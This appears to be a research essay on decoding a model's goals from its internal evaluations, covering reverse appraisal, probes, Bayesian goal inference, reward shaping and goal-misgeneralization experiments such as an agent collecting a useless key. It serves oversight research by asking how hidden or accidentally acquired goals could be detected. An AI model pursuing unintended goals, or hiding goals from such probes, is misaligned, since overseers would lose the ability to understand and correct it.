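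In a second experiment, 926 people imagined a single round and rated from 1 to 7 how likely Ethan was to cooperate next time. After mutual cooperation, the average rating was 3.70 if he showed no reaction, 4.93 if he smiled, and 4.68 if a line of text stated that he liked the outcome. Stating the appraisal therefore raised expectations of cooperation about as much as the smile did. When Ethan had exploited the participant, showing joy made no significant difference, perhaps because the exploitation had already conveyed the same information. In a later experiment with 1,256 people, participants' ratings of how Ethan appraised the outcome accounted for part, and sometimes all, of the effect of his expression on their expectations. These ratings covered goal congruence and blame but not coping potential.

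Hareli and Hess (2019), in *The Reverse Engineering of Emotions*, describe their 2010 study in which participants imagined interviewing a job candidate who had reacted to a failure at work with anger, sadness or no emotion. Participants rated the candidate's character and how the candidate had appraised the failure. Perceived urgency accounted statistically for the impression that an angry candidate was aggressive, and perceived unpleasantness for the impression that the candidate was self-confident. This only weakly supports reading coping potential from anger. Hareli and Hess argue that anger signals confidence because an angry person feels able to deal with the problem, but the appraisal they report as explaining the effect is unpleasantness.

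An emotion depends on beliefs as well as desires, so an observer may have to infer both. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2019), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, express this with Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Here b stands for the person's beliefs, d for their desires, e for the emotion and o for the outcome. Once the observer has seen the emotion and the outcome, the probability of a combination of beliefs and desires is proportional to the probability that this combination would produce the emotion, multiplied by how plausible the combination was beforehand.

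*Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions* (Wu, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people's judgements follow such a rule. In the study's story, Grace hears that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. She may want John to live or to die, and may believe he was on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned whether John had survived, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire. Separate groups supplied the probabilities on the right-hand side of the formula, and its predictions correlated with participants' ratings at 0.95.

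Participants who saw one reaction could generally tell what Grace wanted, but they identified her belief in only two of the eight versions of the story. In a second experiment, participants also saw her face before she learned the outcome, and they identified both her desire and her belief in all eight versions. Grief at the news shows what Grace had hoped for, and a change from relief to grief also shows what she had expected. Readings taken from a language model before and after an event might similarly help to separate what it wants from what it believes.

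Reverse appraisal needs an accurate account of how desires produce emotions, and people's own account is complex. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, studied it with a television game in which two players secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half; if only one steals, that player gets everything; if both steal, they get nothing. The researchers' computer model infers a player's preferences from the player's choice, computes how the player would appraise the result, and predicts 20 emotions. Its agreement with observers' predictions was 0.854 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.762 when the model could not use the player's choice to infer preferences, and to 0.663 when the researchers removed every motive except money. For a given pot, observers expected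 about as much joy from players who had split it as from players who had stolen all of it, so an observer who considered only money would misread that joy.

None of these studies tests whether observers are right about a real person's goals. Ethan had no goals, and Wu and colleagues chose Grace's expressions to fit the mental states they had assigned her. Still, the results support the premise that evaluations can narrow down goals if the observer knows how goals produce evaluations. People can recognise a smile before they know what it is about, but researchers have no established vocabulary for activations.

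### Can a model pursue a goal without evaluating events?

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and use it to open a door. Three rules are enough: at the start, go to the key; with the key, go to the door; at the door, unlock it. An agent that follows them reaches the goal every time without computing how well things are going.

Neural networks can learn policies, or rules for choosing actions, in a similar way. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely if those actions led to high rewards during training. Many of these methods also train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each state, but developers can discard the critic when training ends. The finished agent can then act without computing the evaluations that were used to train it.

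Even an agent that compares its options may not represent how good its situation is. If it scores two actions at 1 and 0.6, it chooses the first, and it would do the same if the scores were 6 and 5.6, or −4 and −4.4. Good choices require only the difference between the scores, so they don't prove that anything in the network distinguishes a promising situation from a hopeless one.

The best argument for the premise is that fixed rules fail when goals and circumstances change. The three rules, for example, are useless if somebody has moved the key. A language model receives a new task with almost every prompt and often meets obstacles that its training did not include, so it can't have a stored response to every combination of goal and obstacle. An estimate of how an obstacle affects the current task would help it decide whether to persist, find another route or give up. Sequeira and colleagues'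 evolutionary search also suggests that such signals are useful. But a network doesn't necessarily compute every quantity that would be useful to it, and a model may evaluate events in some tasks and rely on habit in others. Researchers therefore have to establish the premise separately for each model and kind of task.

### Decoding an evaluation

The closest human precedent for decoding appraisals from internal activity is *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features* (Skerry and Saxe, 2015), a study that scanned the brains of 22 people while they read 200 short stories. Each story described a situation that would cause one of 20 emotions. In one, an airline loses Caitlin's luggage, including the camping gear she needs for her trip, and refuses to compensate her. Other people rated the stories on 38 features drawn from appraisal theory, such as whether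 someone had caused the situation on purpose. A classifier that used only these ratings picked the intended emotion 57% of the time, compared with 65% for people who read the stories and 5% for chance.

Skerry and Saxe then calculated how much brain activity differed between each pair of emotions and compared these differences with the differences in the ratings. In two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds, the 38 features matched the brain activity better than a simple scale of pleasantness and arousal, a set of six basic emotions, or the frequencies of the words in the stories. The correlations were small, averaging 0.08 and 0.06 for individual participants, compared with 0.02 for word frequencies. This comparison concerns the overall pattern, so it doesn't show how accurately anyone could read goal congruence or coping potential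 alone.

Decoding should be easier in a neural network than in a brain. A researcher can record every activation exactly and run the model on thousands of scenarios, while a brain scanner gives blurred, noisy recordings of responses to a few hundred. But this ease makes a successful probe weaker evidence, because the probe may have found only a fact the model needed to understand the text, such as whether a character got what they wanted.

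### Recognising an evaluation without assuming the goal

Researchers can build their conclusion into the labels they use to train a probe. Suppose they reward an agent for collecting coins, calculate the expected reward from coins in each state, and train a probe to predict it. The probe is accurate in new states, and its readings rise as the agent approaches a coin. These results don't show that the agent values coins, because the researchers chose to base the labels on coins.

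If every coin in training lay at the right-hand end of the level, an agent could learn only to go right. Its activations may still encode where the coin is, since it can see the coin. A probe trained on expected reward from coins could therefore succeed as well as it would in an agent whose goal was to get coins. If the researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent would still go right while the probe's reading fell. Only the agent's behaviour would expose the error, but the probe was meant to reveal the goal without relying on behaviour.

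Researchers could reduce the circularity by training a probe on many goals and testing it on one they left out. They might label events for agents that want to deliver parcels, win at chess or find faults in programs, and then check whether the probe correctly identifies setbacks for an agent that wants to recharge. Success would suggest that the probe had found something common to obstructed goals in general. It could not have learned to associate low battery charge with setbacks, because recharging was absent from its training. The researchers could then apply the probe to a model whose goal they did not know.

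However, the goals available for training are usually those that researchers can write in a prompt or reward explicitly. A lasting goal that a model acquired by accident might not use the same representation. A probe could therefore pass every test on stated goals and still miss an unstated one, and researchers would not have the correct labels to detect the failure. They can deliberately train models to have known goals and check the probe against those, but goals acquired by accident may still look different inside the model.

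Another approach is to take the labels from the model's own choices, so that researchers don't decide what it should like. This assumes that the model chooses what it evaluates favourably. Labels can also be based on emotion words, for example by recording activations while a model writes about despair. This avoids naming any goal, but the activations may capture only how people conventionally write about despair.

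### Finding whose evaluation it is

Skerry and Saxe asked their participants to rate the intensity of each character's experience. The brain activity therefore reflected how a situation affected the character's goals, although the participants had lost nothing. A researcher who mistook Caitlin's appraisal for a participant's own would wrongly infer that the participant shared her urgent need for camping gear.

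The premise is easiest to defend for an agent alone in a maze, where there are no other agents' goals for the activations to represent, and much harder for a language model, which learned from text full of other people's hopes and setbacks. If intervening on an evaluation changes the model's own plan, that is better evidence that the evaluation belongs to the model than simply reading it from the activations. Even then, a model writing a story may act on the evaluations of the character it is playing.

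### Comparing candidate goals

Suppose researchers have overcome these difficulties and can tell whether a programming assistant appraises an event negatively. They consider three possible goals equally likely: releasing the program on time, making the tests pass, and finding faults. They then observe a test failing an hour before the release. On another occasion, all the tests pass, but the server that was going to publish the program breaks down. The assistant appraises both events negatively.

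For each event, the researchers need each goal's likelihood, which is the probability of a negative appraisal if the model has that goal. They multiply each goal's prior probability by its likelihood and rescale the results to add up to 1.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood, failed test | Posterior after first event | Likelihood, broken server | Posterior after both events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on time | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.83 |
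| Make tests pass | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Find faults | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The three products after both events are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.77, gives the final column.

The failed test makes fault-finding unlikely but can't distinguish the other two goals, because both predict the same reaction. A second event with the same likelihoods would have brought each of those two goals to a probability of 0.50, and more such events would not have separated them. The most useful event is one for which the leading goals predict different reactions. The broken server is such an event because it blocks the release without affecting the tests.

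Terada, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions in Social Dilemmas*, give an example from the prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a player who cares about both players' earnings shows joy after mutual cooperation, and one who cares only about their own shows regret. Both are angry when the other player exploits them, so that anger doesn't show which motive a player has. Terada and colleagues tested the model on data from 711 people who played 20 rounds against an emotionally expressive character. The orientation the model inferred for the character correlated only modestly (0.36) with the reputation participants gave it at the end.

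Three further conditions affect how much confidence a result like 0.83 deserves:

- **The list of goals has to include the right one.** Suppose the researchers had considered a fourth goal, earning the approval of whoever is supervising the release, with likelihoods of 0.8 for both events. With equal priors for all four goals, this one and releasing on time would each end with a probability of 0.45. The money-only version of Houlihan and colleagues' model has the same weakness, since it leaves out the motives that explain guilt and envy.
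- **The readings have to be accurate.** If the probe reports the wrong sign 20% of the time, a likelihood of 0.8 becomes 0.68 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.26. The final probability of releasing on time falls from 0.83 to 0.60.
- **The events have to provide separate evidence.** Two paraphrases of the same failed test are almost a single observation, and multiplying their likelihoods counts it twice.

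The likelihoods must come from a theory of how each goal produces appraisals. Here, both the likelihoods and the priors are invented. A researcher could estimate the likelihoods by explicitly giving the model each goal and recording its appraisals, but this assumes that the model would appraise events the same way if it had the goal without being given it.

### What values reveal about rewards

An agent may evaluate something favourably for its own sake (a final goal) or because it leads to something else (an instrumental goal). A single favourable reading isn't enough to distinguish the two, but for an agent that learns from rewards, a complete set of values is enough under certain assumptions.

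The value V(s) of a state s is the reward the agent expects from its next step plus the discounted value of the state where it expects to be afterwards. Rearranging this gives

expected reward = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and E stands for the average over the next states the agent might reach. For the agent with the key and the door, let γ be 0.9 and let the only reward be 1 for reaching the goal, where the episode ends. At the door, the agent is one step from the reward, so the value is 1. With the key it is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and at the start it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

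| State | Value | Discounted value of next state | Expected reward for next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0 |
| Key | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Door | 1 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 1 |

The subtraction shows that the high value of holding the key comes entirely from what the key makes possible. A researcher who saw only the high value might conclude that the agent likes keys. If the agent also received a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key, the value at the start would be 1.01. The subtraction would then give 1.01 − 0.81 = 0.2, so the key would be partly a final goal.

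### Why prediction errors are not enough

Many appraisal signals measure changes in prospects rather than the prospects themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' formulas, for example, relevance and congruence both depend on the prediction error. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) implies that such signals leave part of the reward undetermined.

Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, with 0 for states where the episode ends. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, add this bonus to its reward:

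F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such bonuses, known as potential-based reward shaping, never change which policy is best. Along any path, the agent loses on leaving a high-potential state whatever it gained by entering it. Only the potential of its current state doesn't cancel, so the new value of each state is V(s) − Φ(s).

With a learning rate of 1, the new prediction error is

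Δ = [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

All the potentials cancel, leaving r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the original prediction error.

For example, if the state of holding the key has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has a potential of 0, the agent now receives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for picking up the key and −0.5 for moving on to the door.

| | Original agent | Agent with bonuses |
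|---|---|---|
| Reward for picking up the key | 0 | 0.45 |
| Reward for moving from key to door | 0 | −0.5 |
| Reward for reaching the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Value of holding the key | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Prediction error if everything goes as expected | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error if the door turns out to be bricked up | −0.9 | −0.9 |

In the last row, an agent with the key arrives to find that no further reward is possible. The error is 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for the original agent and −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 for the agent with bonuses. An observer with perfect readings of relevance and congruence, as Zhang and colleagues define them, could not tell which agent is rewarded for picking up a key. Their measure of power wouldn't help either, because it depends only on the differences between the q-values in a state, and the bonuses shift all of those q-values by the same amount.

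This ambiguity is fairly harmless for predicting behaviour. The two agents have the same best policy, and they would still share one if somebody rearranged the maze. If two reward functions produce the same prediction error for every possible step, they can differ only by bonuses of this kind. A researcher with a complete set of prediction errors could therefore work out the agent's best policy, but not which steps it finds rewarding. Real readings are far from complete. A fully trained agent in a predictable environment has prediction errors of zero whatever its goal, so a researcher would have to surprise it in many different ways.

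### Scale, discount and dynamics

Recovering rewards from values requires all of the following conditions to hold, not just a probe that rises when things go well. Small departures from these conditions can lead us to infer rewards that don't exist.

The first condition concerns scale. If the probe outputs aV + b instead of V, the recovered rewards are multiplied by a, which is harmless as long as a is positive. The constant b also adds b(1 − γ) to the reward at every step. This makes no difference to the best policy in a task that never ends, but in other tasks it can look like a preference for long or short episodes. A curved scale is worse because it can change the sign of a reward. If the probe outputs the square of each value, the readings are 0.656, 0.81 and 1, and the subtraction gives −0.07, −0.09 and 1. The probe still ranks the states correctly, but the researcher would conclude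 that the agent dislikes picking up the key and walking to the door, so correct ranking is not enough.

The researcher also has to know the discount factor. If the researcher has the correct values but assumes a γ of 0.8, the subtraction gives 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 for the first step and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for the second, which makes the key look like a minor final goal. A language model may not have a single discount factor, and if it does, it may not match the one its developers used in training.

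Finally, the calculation depends on the dynamics, meaning what the agent thinks will happen next, including what it will do itself. Suppose the agent believes the key has a 50% chance of fitting and that failure ends the episode with no reward. If it learns whether the key fits as it reaches the door, holding the key is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A researcher who assumes the key always fits calculates 0.45 − 0.9 = −0.45 and mistakes the agent's doubt for a dislike of walking to the door. Wu and colleagues' participants faced a similar problem when they had to work out Grace's beliefs as well as her desires.

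The calculation can't show whether its input is a value, because any set of numbers assigned to the states would be the correct values under some reward function. If a probe had picked up the number of letters in each place's name, the subtraction would still produce rewards. Researchers therefore need separate evidence that the reading is an evaluation, such as finding that the recovered rewards predict what the agent does in new situations.

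### Compared with inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers could also infer a model's goals from its behaviour, without examining its activations. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a basic limit of this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). An agent's behaviour depends on both its reward function and its planner, the process that turns rewards into actions. Observers see only the behaviour, and different combinations of reward function and planner can produce the same behaviour. An agent that always opens doors might want to open them and plan well. It might want to avoid opening them but plan so badly that it always does the opposite. Or it might want nothing and follow a fixed rule.

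Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such degenerate explanations can be about as simple as any available, and often simpler than the true one when the agent has complicated flaws, as people do. An observer therefore has to assume something about how rational the agent is, because they cannot work this out from its behaviour alone.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study a different limit in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on how well its past behaviour can predict its actions in a new environment. Agents that act alike in familiar environments can act differently in new ones if their beliefs differ.

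Internal readings could supply some of the missing evidence. A researcher can describe an event to a model, such as a broken server or a cancelled release, and record the model's evaluation without giving it the chance to act. This also provides evidence about events that would be rare or dangerous in practice. Readings could also distinguish between Armstrong and Mindermann's three explanations. The agent that wants to open the door should evaluate reaching it favourably, the one that wants to avoid opening it should evaluate reaching it unfavourably, and the one that follows a fixed rule need not evaluate reaching it at all.

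But to separate the first two agents, the researcher has to know which end of the probe's scale means "favourable". If they decide this by assuming that a model moves towards what it evaluates favourably, they have already assumed that it plans well. Labels based on stated goals avoid that assumption only if the model represents its own goals the same way it represents goals it has been given.

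## Goal relevance: does the model represent what matters to its task?

Researchers can look for goal relevance without knowing whether a model represents an event as good or bad for its goal. If an assistant's task is to release a program, a signal of relevance should be strong both when the publishing server breaks down and when somebody repairs it. If the same assistant is translating a poem instead, the signal should be weak for both events.

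Several other quantities tend to rise with relevance. The following events separate relevance from three of them in the case of an assistant that has to release a program today.

| Rival signal | Event | Relevance | Rival signal's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic similarity | A magazine prints an article about software releases | low | high |
| Surprise | The program finishes uploading exactly on schedule | high | low |
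| Emotional intensity | A stranger's house burns down | low | high |

The second row is also a problem for formulas that equate relevance with prediction error. A fourth rival is attention weight, which measures how strongly a model draws on one token when it updates another. A model may draw heavily on a token that doesn't affect what it does.

### Changing the goal while keeping the event

The basic test is to hold the event fixed, change the goal, and see whether the signal changes. A version with two events and two goals is more informative. Let R(e, g) be the reading for event e under goal g. Event 1 is the server breaking down and event 2 is a hotel cancelling a booking. Goal 1 is to release the program and goal 2 is to organise a conference. If R measures relevance, this sum should be positive:

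R(e₁, g₁) + R(e₂, g₂) − R(e₁, g₂) − R(e₂, g₁)

For example, if the readings are 0.9 and 0.8 for the matching pairs and 0.3 and 0.4 for the others, the result is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.0. A signal for emotional intensity might be 0.3 for the server event and 0.7 for the hotel event under either goal, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.7 = 0. Anything that depends only on the event, or only on the goal, also cancels.

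Topic similarity doesn't cancel out, because a server is closer in topic to a software release than to a conference. Surprise may not cancel out either, since a goal can make some events easier to predict. Researchers therefore need events that matter for reasons unrelated to topic, such as a missed train when the passenger is the only employee who has the password. They also need control prompts that mention a topic without making it part of the task. To test whether the model uses the relevance signal, they can strengthen it for something irrelevant and see whether the model starts treating that thing as part of its task.

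### Goal locations in maze-solving networks

Earlier researchers asked the simpler question of whether a network represents where its goal is. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examines a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including the one between the cheese and the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

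About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11%. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at that layer often sent the network to a different part of the maze.

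These interventions show that the network used the channels to choose its route. But the channels encode the cheese's location, and the network could still ignore the cheese and head for the corner. It also took no instructions, so the researchers couldn't give it a different goal in the same maze and check whether the channels stopped tracking the cheese.

### A language model in a grid world

A language model can receive its goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, as it moved through text grids. Each cell contained a symbol for a wall, an open space, the agent (A) or the goal (G). They prompted the model to reach G in as few steps as possible, and it reasoned in text before each move.

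The researchers first compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7 × 7 grids to 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids, and from 100% without obstacles to 66.6% in the most maze-like grids. The model's choices also varied more on harder grids. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. The model therefore seemed to respond to the difficulty of the task rather than to a grid's particular layout.

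They then probed the activations at three tokens just before the reasoning began and three just after it ended. The first probe took these activations and the coordinates of a cell, and classified the cell as agent, goal, wall, open space or padding outside the grid. A neural network with one hidden layer was right for about 70% of cells, and for 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of that size. The neural probe found 83–99% of goals and 72–100% of agents, depending on grid size, but was worse at finding walls. It also gave the goal and agent labels to neighbouring cells, though its top predictions for the two locations were less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

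Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. But the linear probe had little chance of succeeding, because it adds separate contributions from the activations and the coordinates and so can't detect whether a given cell matches the goal's location. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, point out this flaw in their own version of the probe.

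Other probes looked for the distance to the goal and the planned moves:

| Probe | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal, average error (neural probe) | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |
| Distance to goal, average error (linear probe) | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps |
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The probe for planned moves predicted ten moves at once. Applied before the model reasoned, it got all of the first five right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But random guessing is easy to beat here, because an agent often takes several steps in the same direction.

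The decoded map helped explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been optimal if the map had been correct. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid. But at least 60% of the moves that were wrong according to the map were right in the real grid, so the model often had better information than the probe recovered.

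### What reasoning does to the goal's location

After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, and the probe found fewer goals and agents. The next move became easier to decode, while sequences of five or more moves became harder. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the layout of the grid and towards the immediate choice.

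The model may still be keeping track of the goal. Dimofte and colleagues probed tokens throughout the reasoning in similar grids for whether the goal lay to the left or right of the agent. They ranked the tokens by how strongly each activation inclined the model to produce direction words, such as "left". For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's accuracy rose from 66% at the lowest-ranked tokens to 94% at the highest-ranked ones, with chance at 50%. The goal's direction is therefore available during reasoning, and the last few tokens may be a poor place to probe for it. However, the goal's side also helps predict the next move, so the probe may partly have been detecting the model's planned move.

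Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model used the activations they had probed, by copying activations between runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens that described the grid, but copying all layers at once did. The information that determines the move seems to be spread across layers, so the evidence that the model uses the decoded location is weaker than for the maze-solving network.

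### Why a goal's location is not an appraisal

A model can encode the location of G without evaluating anything by whether it helps the agent get there, just as the agent that has only learned to go right can still see the coin. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, G was always the goal, so their probe couldn't distinguish "the cell marked G" from "the cell the agent has to reach". Grids with two marked cells, G and H, would separate these possibilities if the prompt varied which one was the goal.

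Successfully decoding distance to the goal is weak evidence of what a network has computed, even though distance seems closer to an evaluation because being nearer is better. A probe can calculate distance roughly from the positions of the agent and the goal. In a maze tested in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a neural probe predicted distance almost perfectly from the goal's raw coordinates. It did just as well from a random transformation of those coordinates and from a representation that a network had learned.

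Walls would make a better test of relevance. A new wall matters to the agent if it blocks the shortest route to the goal, but not if it is in a far corner. If the model represents relevance, its activations should distinguish the two walls, and the difference should reverse when the goal moves to the far corner. The two walls would have to be the same distance from the agent, so that the probe couldn't simply detect which one was nearer.

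### The same scene with a different goal

*Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Song, Lepori and Pavlick, 2026) comes closest to the proposed test. Song and colleagues gave two vision-language models a question followed by a picture of three coloured shapes. They then used linear probes to predict, from the activations for one shape, whether the question was about that shape. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When they replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of the shapes, or a mention of absent shapes, accuracy stayed at chance.

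Questions like "What shapes are above the green square?" also rule out simple word matching, because they mention neither the shape above the square nor the other shape that the probe had to distinguish from it.

The models used this signal. Song and colleagues kept the picture fixed, changed the question, and averaged the resulting differences in a shape's activations to get a vector. When they added this vector to the activations for a blue cross and asked how many green shapes there were, the model's answer changed from one to two. In one of the models, such interventions worked about 60% of the time for counting and almost always for the other questions, more often than random vectors of the same length did. The vectors mostly transferred between kinds of question and also worked on photographs.

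This is good evidence for an abstract marker that depends on the task, but the marker may mean "this belongs to the answer" rather than "this matters". The green square matters, since a model can't answer the question without finding it, yet Song and colleagues left it out of their labels. Their pictures also contain no events that could help or hinder a goal.

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, to predict how close the robot was to success. They then kept the image fixed and swapped the instruction. The scores changed, but the original instruction scored higher than the replacement in only 53.7% of pairs, and in 45.5% and 37.1% with two other probes. For the first probe, this figure ranged from 9.2% when the task was to open the top drawer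 to 90.8% for a task with a wine rack. A signal can therefore change with the goal without consistently reflecting how well the scene fits that goal.

A model can also encode its instruction without needing it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang identified the category of prompt that robot models had received, such as correct or empty, with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded 96% of the time with an empty prompt when the scene made the task clear. When the scene fit several tasks, the model succeeded 12% of the time without an instruction. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers kept an ambiguous scene fixed and swapped the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of episodes. Experiments that swap goals therefore need scenes that fit more than one goal.

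Robot experiments also show that attention weight is a poor measure of relevance. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved objects from where π0.5 had learned to find them. Attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm reached it in only 29 of 200 episodes and usually went to the old place. When the researchers stopped the parts of the model that generate actions from reading the instruction directly, the arm reached the object in 64 episodes. Those parts' attention to the object hardly changed, even though its location now guided the arm more than twice as often.

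### The useless key

In another experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the grid sometimes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, GPT-OSS-20B collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

These figures suggest that the key attracted the model, but the attraction may be weaker than they imply. About 97% of the model's moves were optimal, so the 75% applies to a small minority. Some moves would also have gone towards the key by chance. Picking up the key was automatic, so a key that happened to lie on a shortest route would count towards the 17%.

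Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% we would expect if it had no preference. The researchers also ran the model on matching grids without the key, but they don't report how often it took the same route. It reached the goal slightly less often with the key (71.4%) than without (75.5%).

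Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also be the cause, since it explains that keys unlock doors, stresses that the agent must collect a key before opening a door, and states whether the agent is carrying one. The model could head for the key because of this information, without any lasting interest in keys.

Reinforcement learning can produce a lasting interest of this kind. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. The mouse can reach at most three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent prioritises collecting them too highly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek one coloured shape in a maze and then another. The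 agents kept their preferences for features of the first shape after the second stage. Both results come from behaviour alone, and neither involves a language model.

### How to tell whether the key seemed relevant

Arghal and colleagues didn't probe for the key, so their results can't show whether the model represented it as relevant. A suitable probe would have to learn relevance from other objects and goals, such as tickets for trains and batteries for torches. Researchers could first check that it gives a high reading for the key when a door blocks the way. They could then remove the door and compare three explanations, which make different predictions:

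| Explanation | Reading for the useless key | Reading if the prompt says keys do nothing | Effect of weakening the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model mistakenly thinks it needs the key | high | low | fewer detours |
| The model wants keys for their own sake | high | high | fewer detours |
| The model moves towards keys out of habit | low | low | no change |

The experiment would need a second object that is equally prominent in the prompt but never useful, such as a coin. If the probe gave the coin the same high reading, it would probably be detecting whatever the prompt mentions.

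When the model gets the same grid and prompt in two runs, its activations before reasoning are the same in both, so they can't explain why it makes a detour to collect the key in one run and ignores it in the other. Researchers would have to take readings during the reasoning, before the model chooses a move, and check whether they are higher in the runs where it goes for the key.

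## Goal congruence in choices: preference vectors

Unlike goal relevance, goal congruence distinguishes a server breaking down from somebody repairing it. One place to look for goal congruence is a model's choices. If a language model regularly picks one task over another, it may internally represent the first as more favourable. Researchers can use those choices as labels for a probe.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B. Their results are mainly evidence about whether researchers can decode an evaluation and recognise it as one without first naming a goal. They are weaker evidence about which goal underlies the evaluation.

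### Evaluative and descriptive representations

Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation encodes what the thing is like. In their example, a mind can represent an ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive).

A model's representation of content is easy to confuse with its evaluation of that content because the two often correlate. If a model likes mathematics, a probe that only detects equations will predict many of its choices. A change in preferences helps distinguish them, because a model that has started to dislike mathematics still represents the same equations, but its evaluation of them should fall.

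Gilg and colleagues therefore set three tests for an evaluative representation:

1. Its readings match the model's preferences, including for new tasks and in new situations.
2. If the model comes to like a task more or less than before, the reading for that task moves accordingly.
3. Steering with it alters the model's choices.

A descriptive feature can easily pass the first test but should have trouble with the second. The third test checks whether the representation influences the model's choices.

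### From choices to utilities

The method for measuring preferences comes from *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer.

The order of the options can affect a model's choice. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. But it consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, so always answering "A" counts as a 50–50 preference.

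They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, the utility of outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

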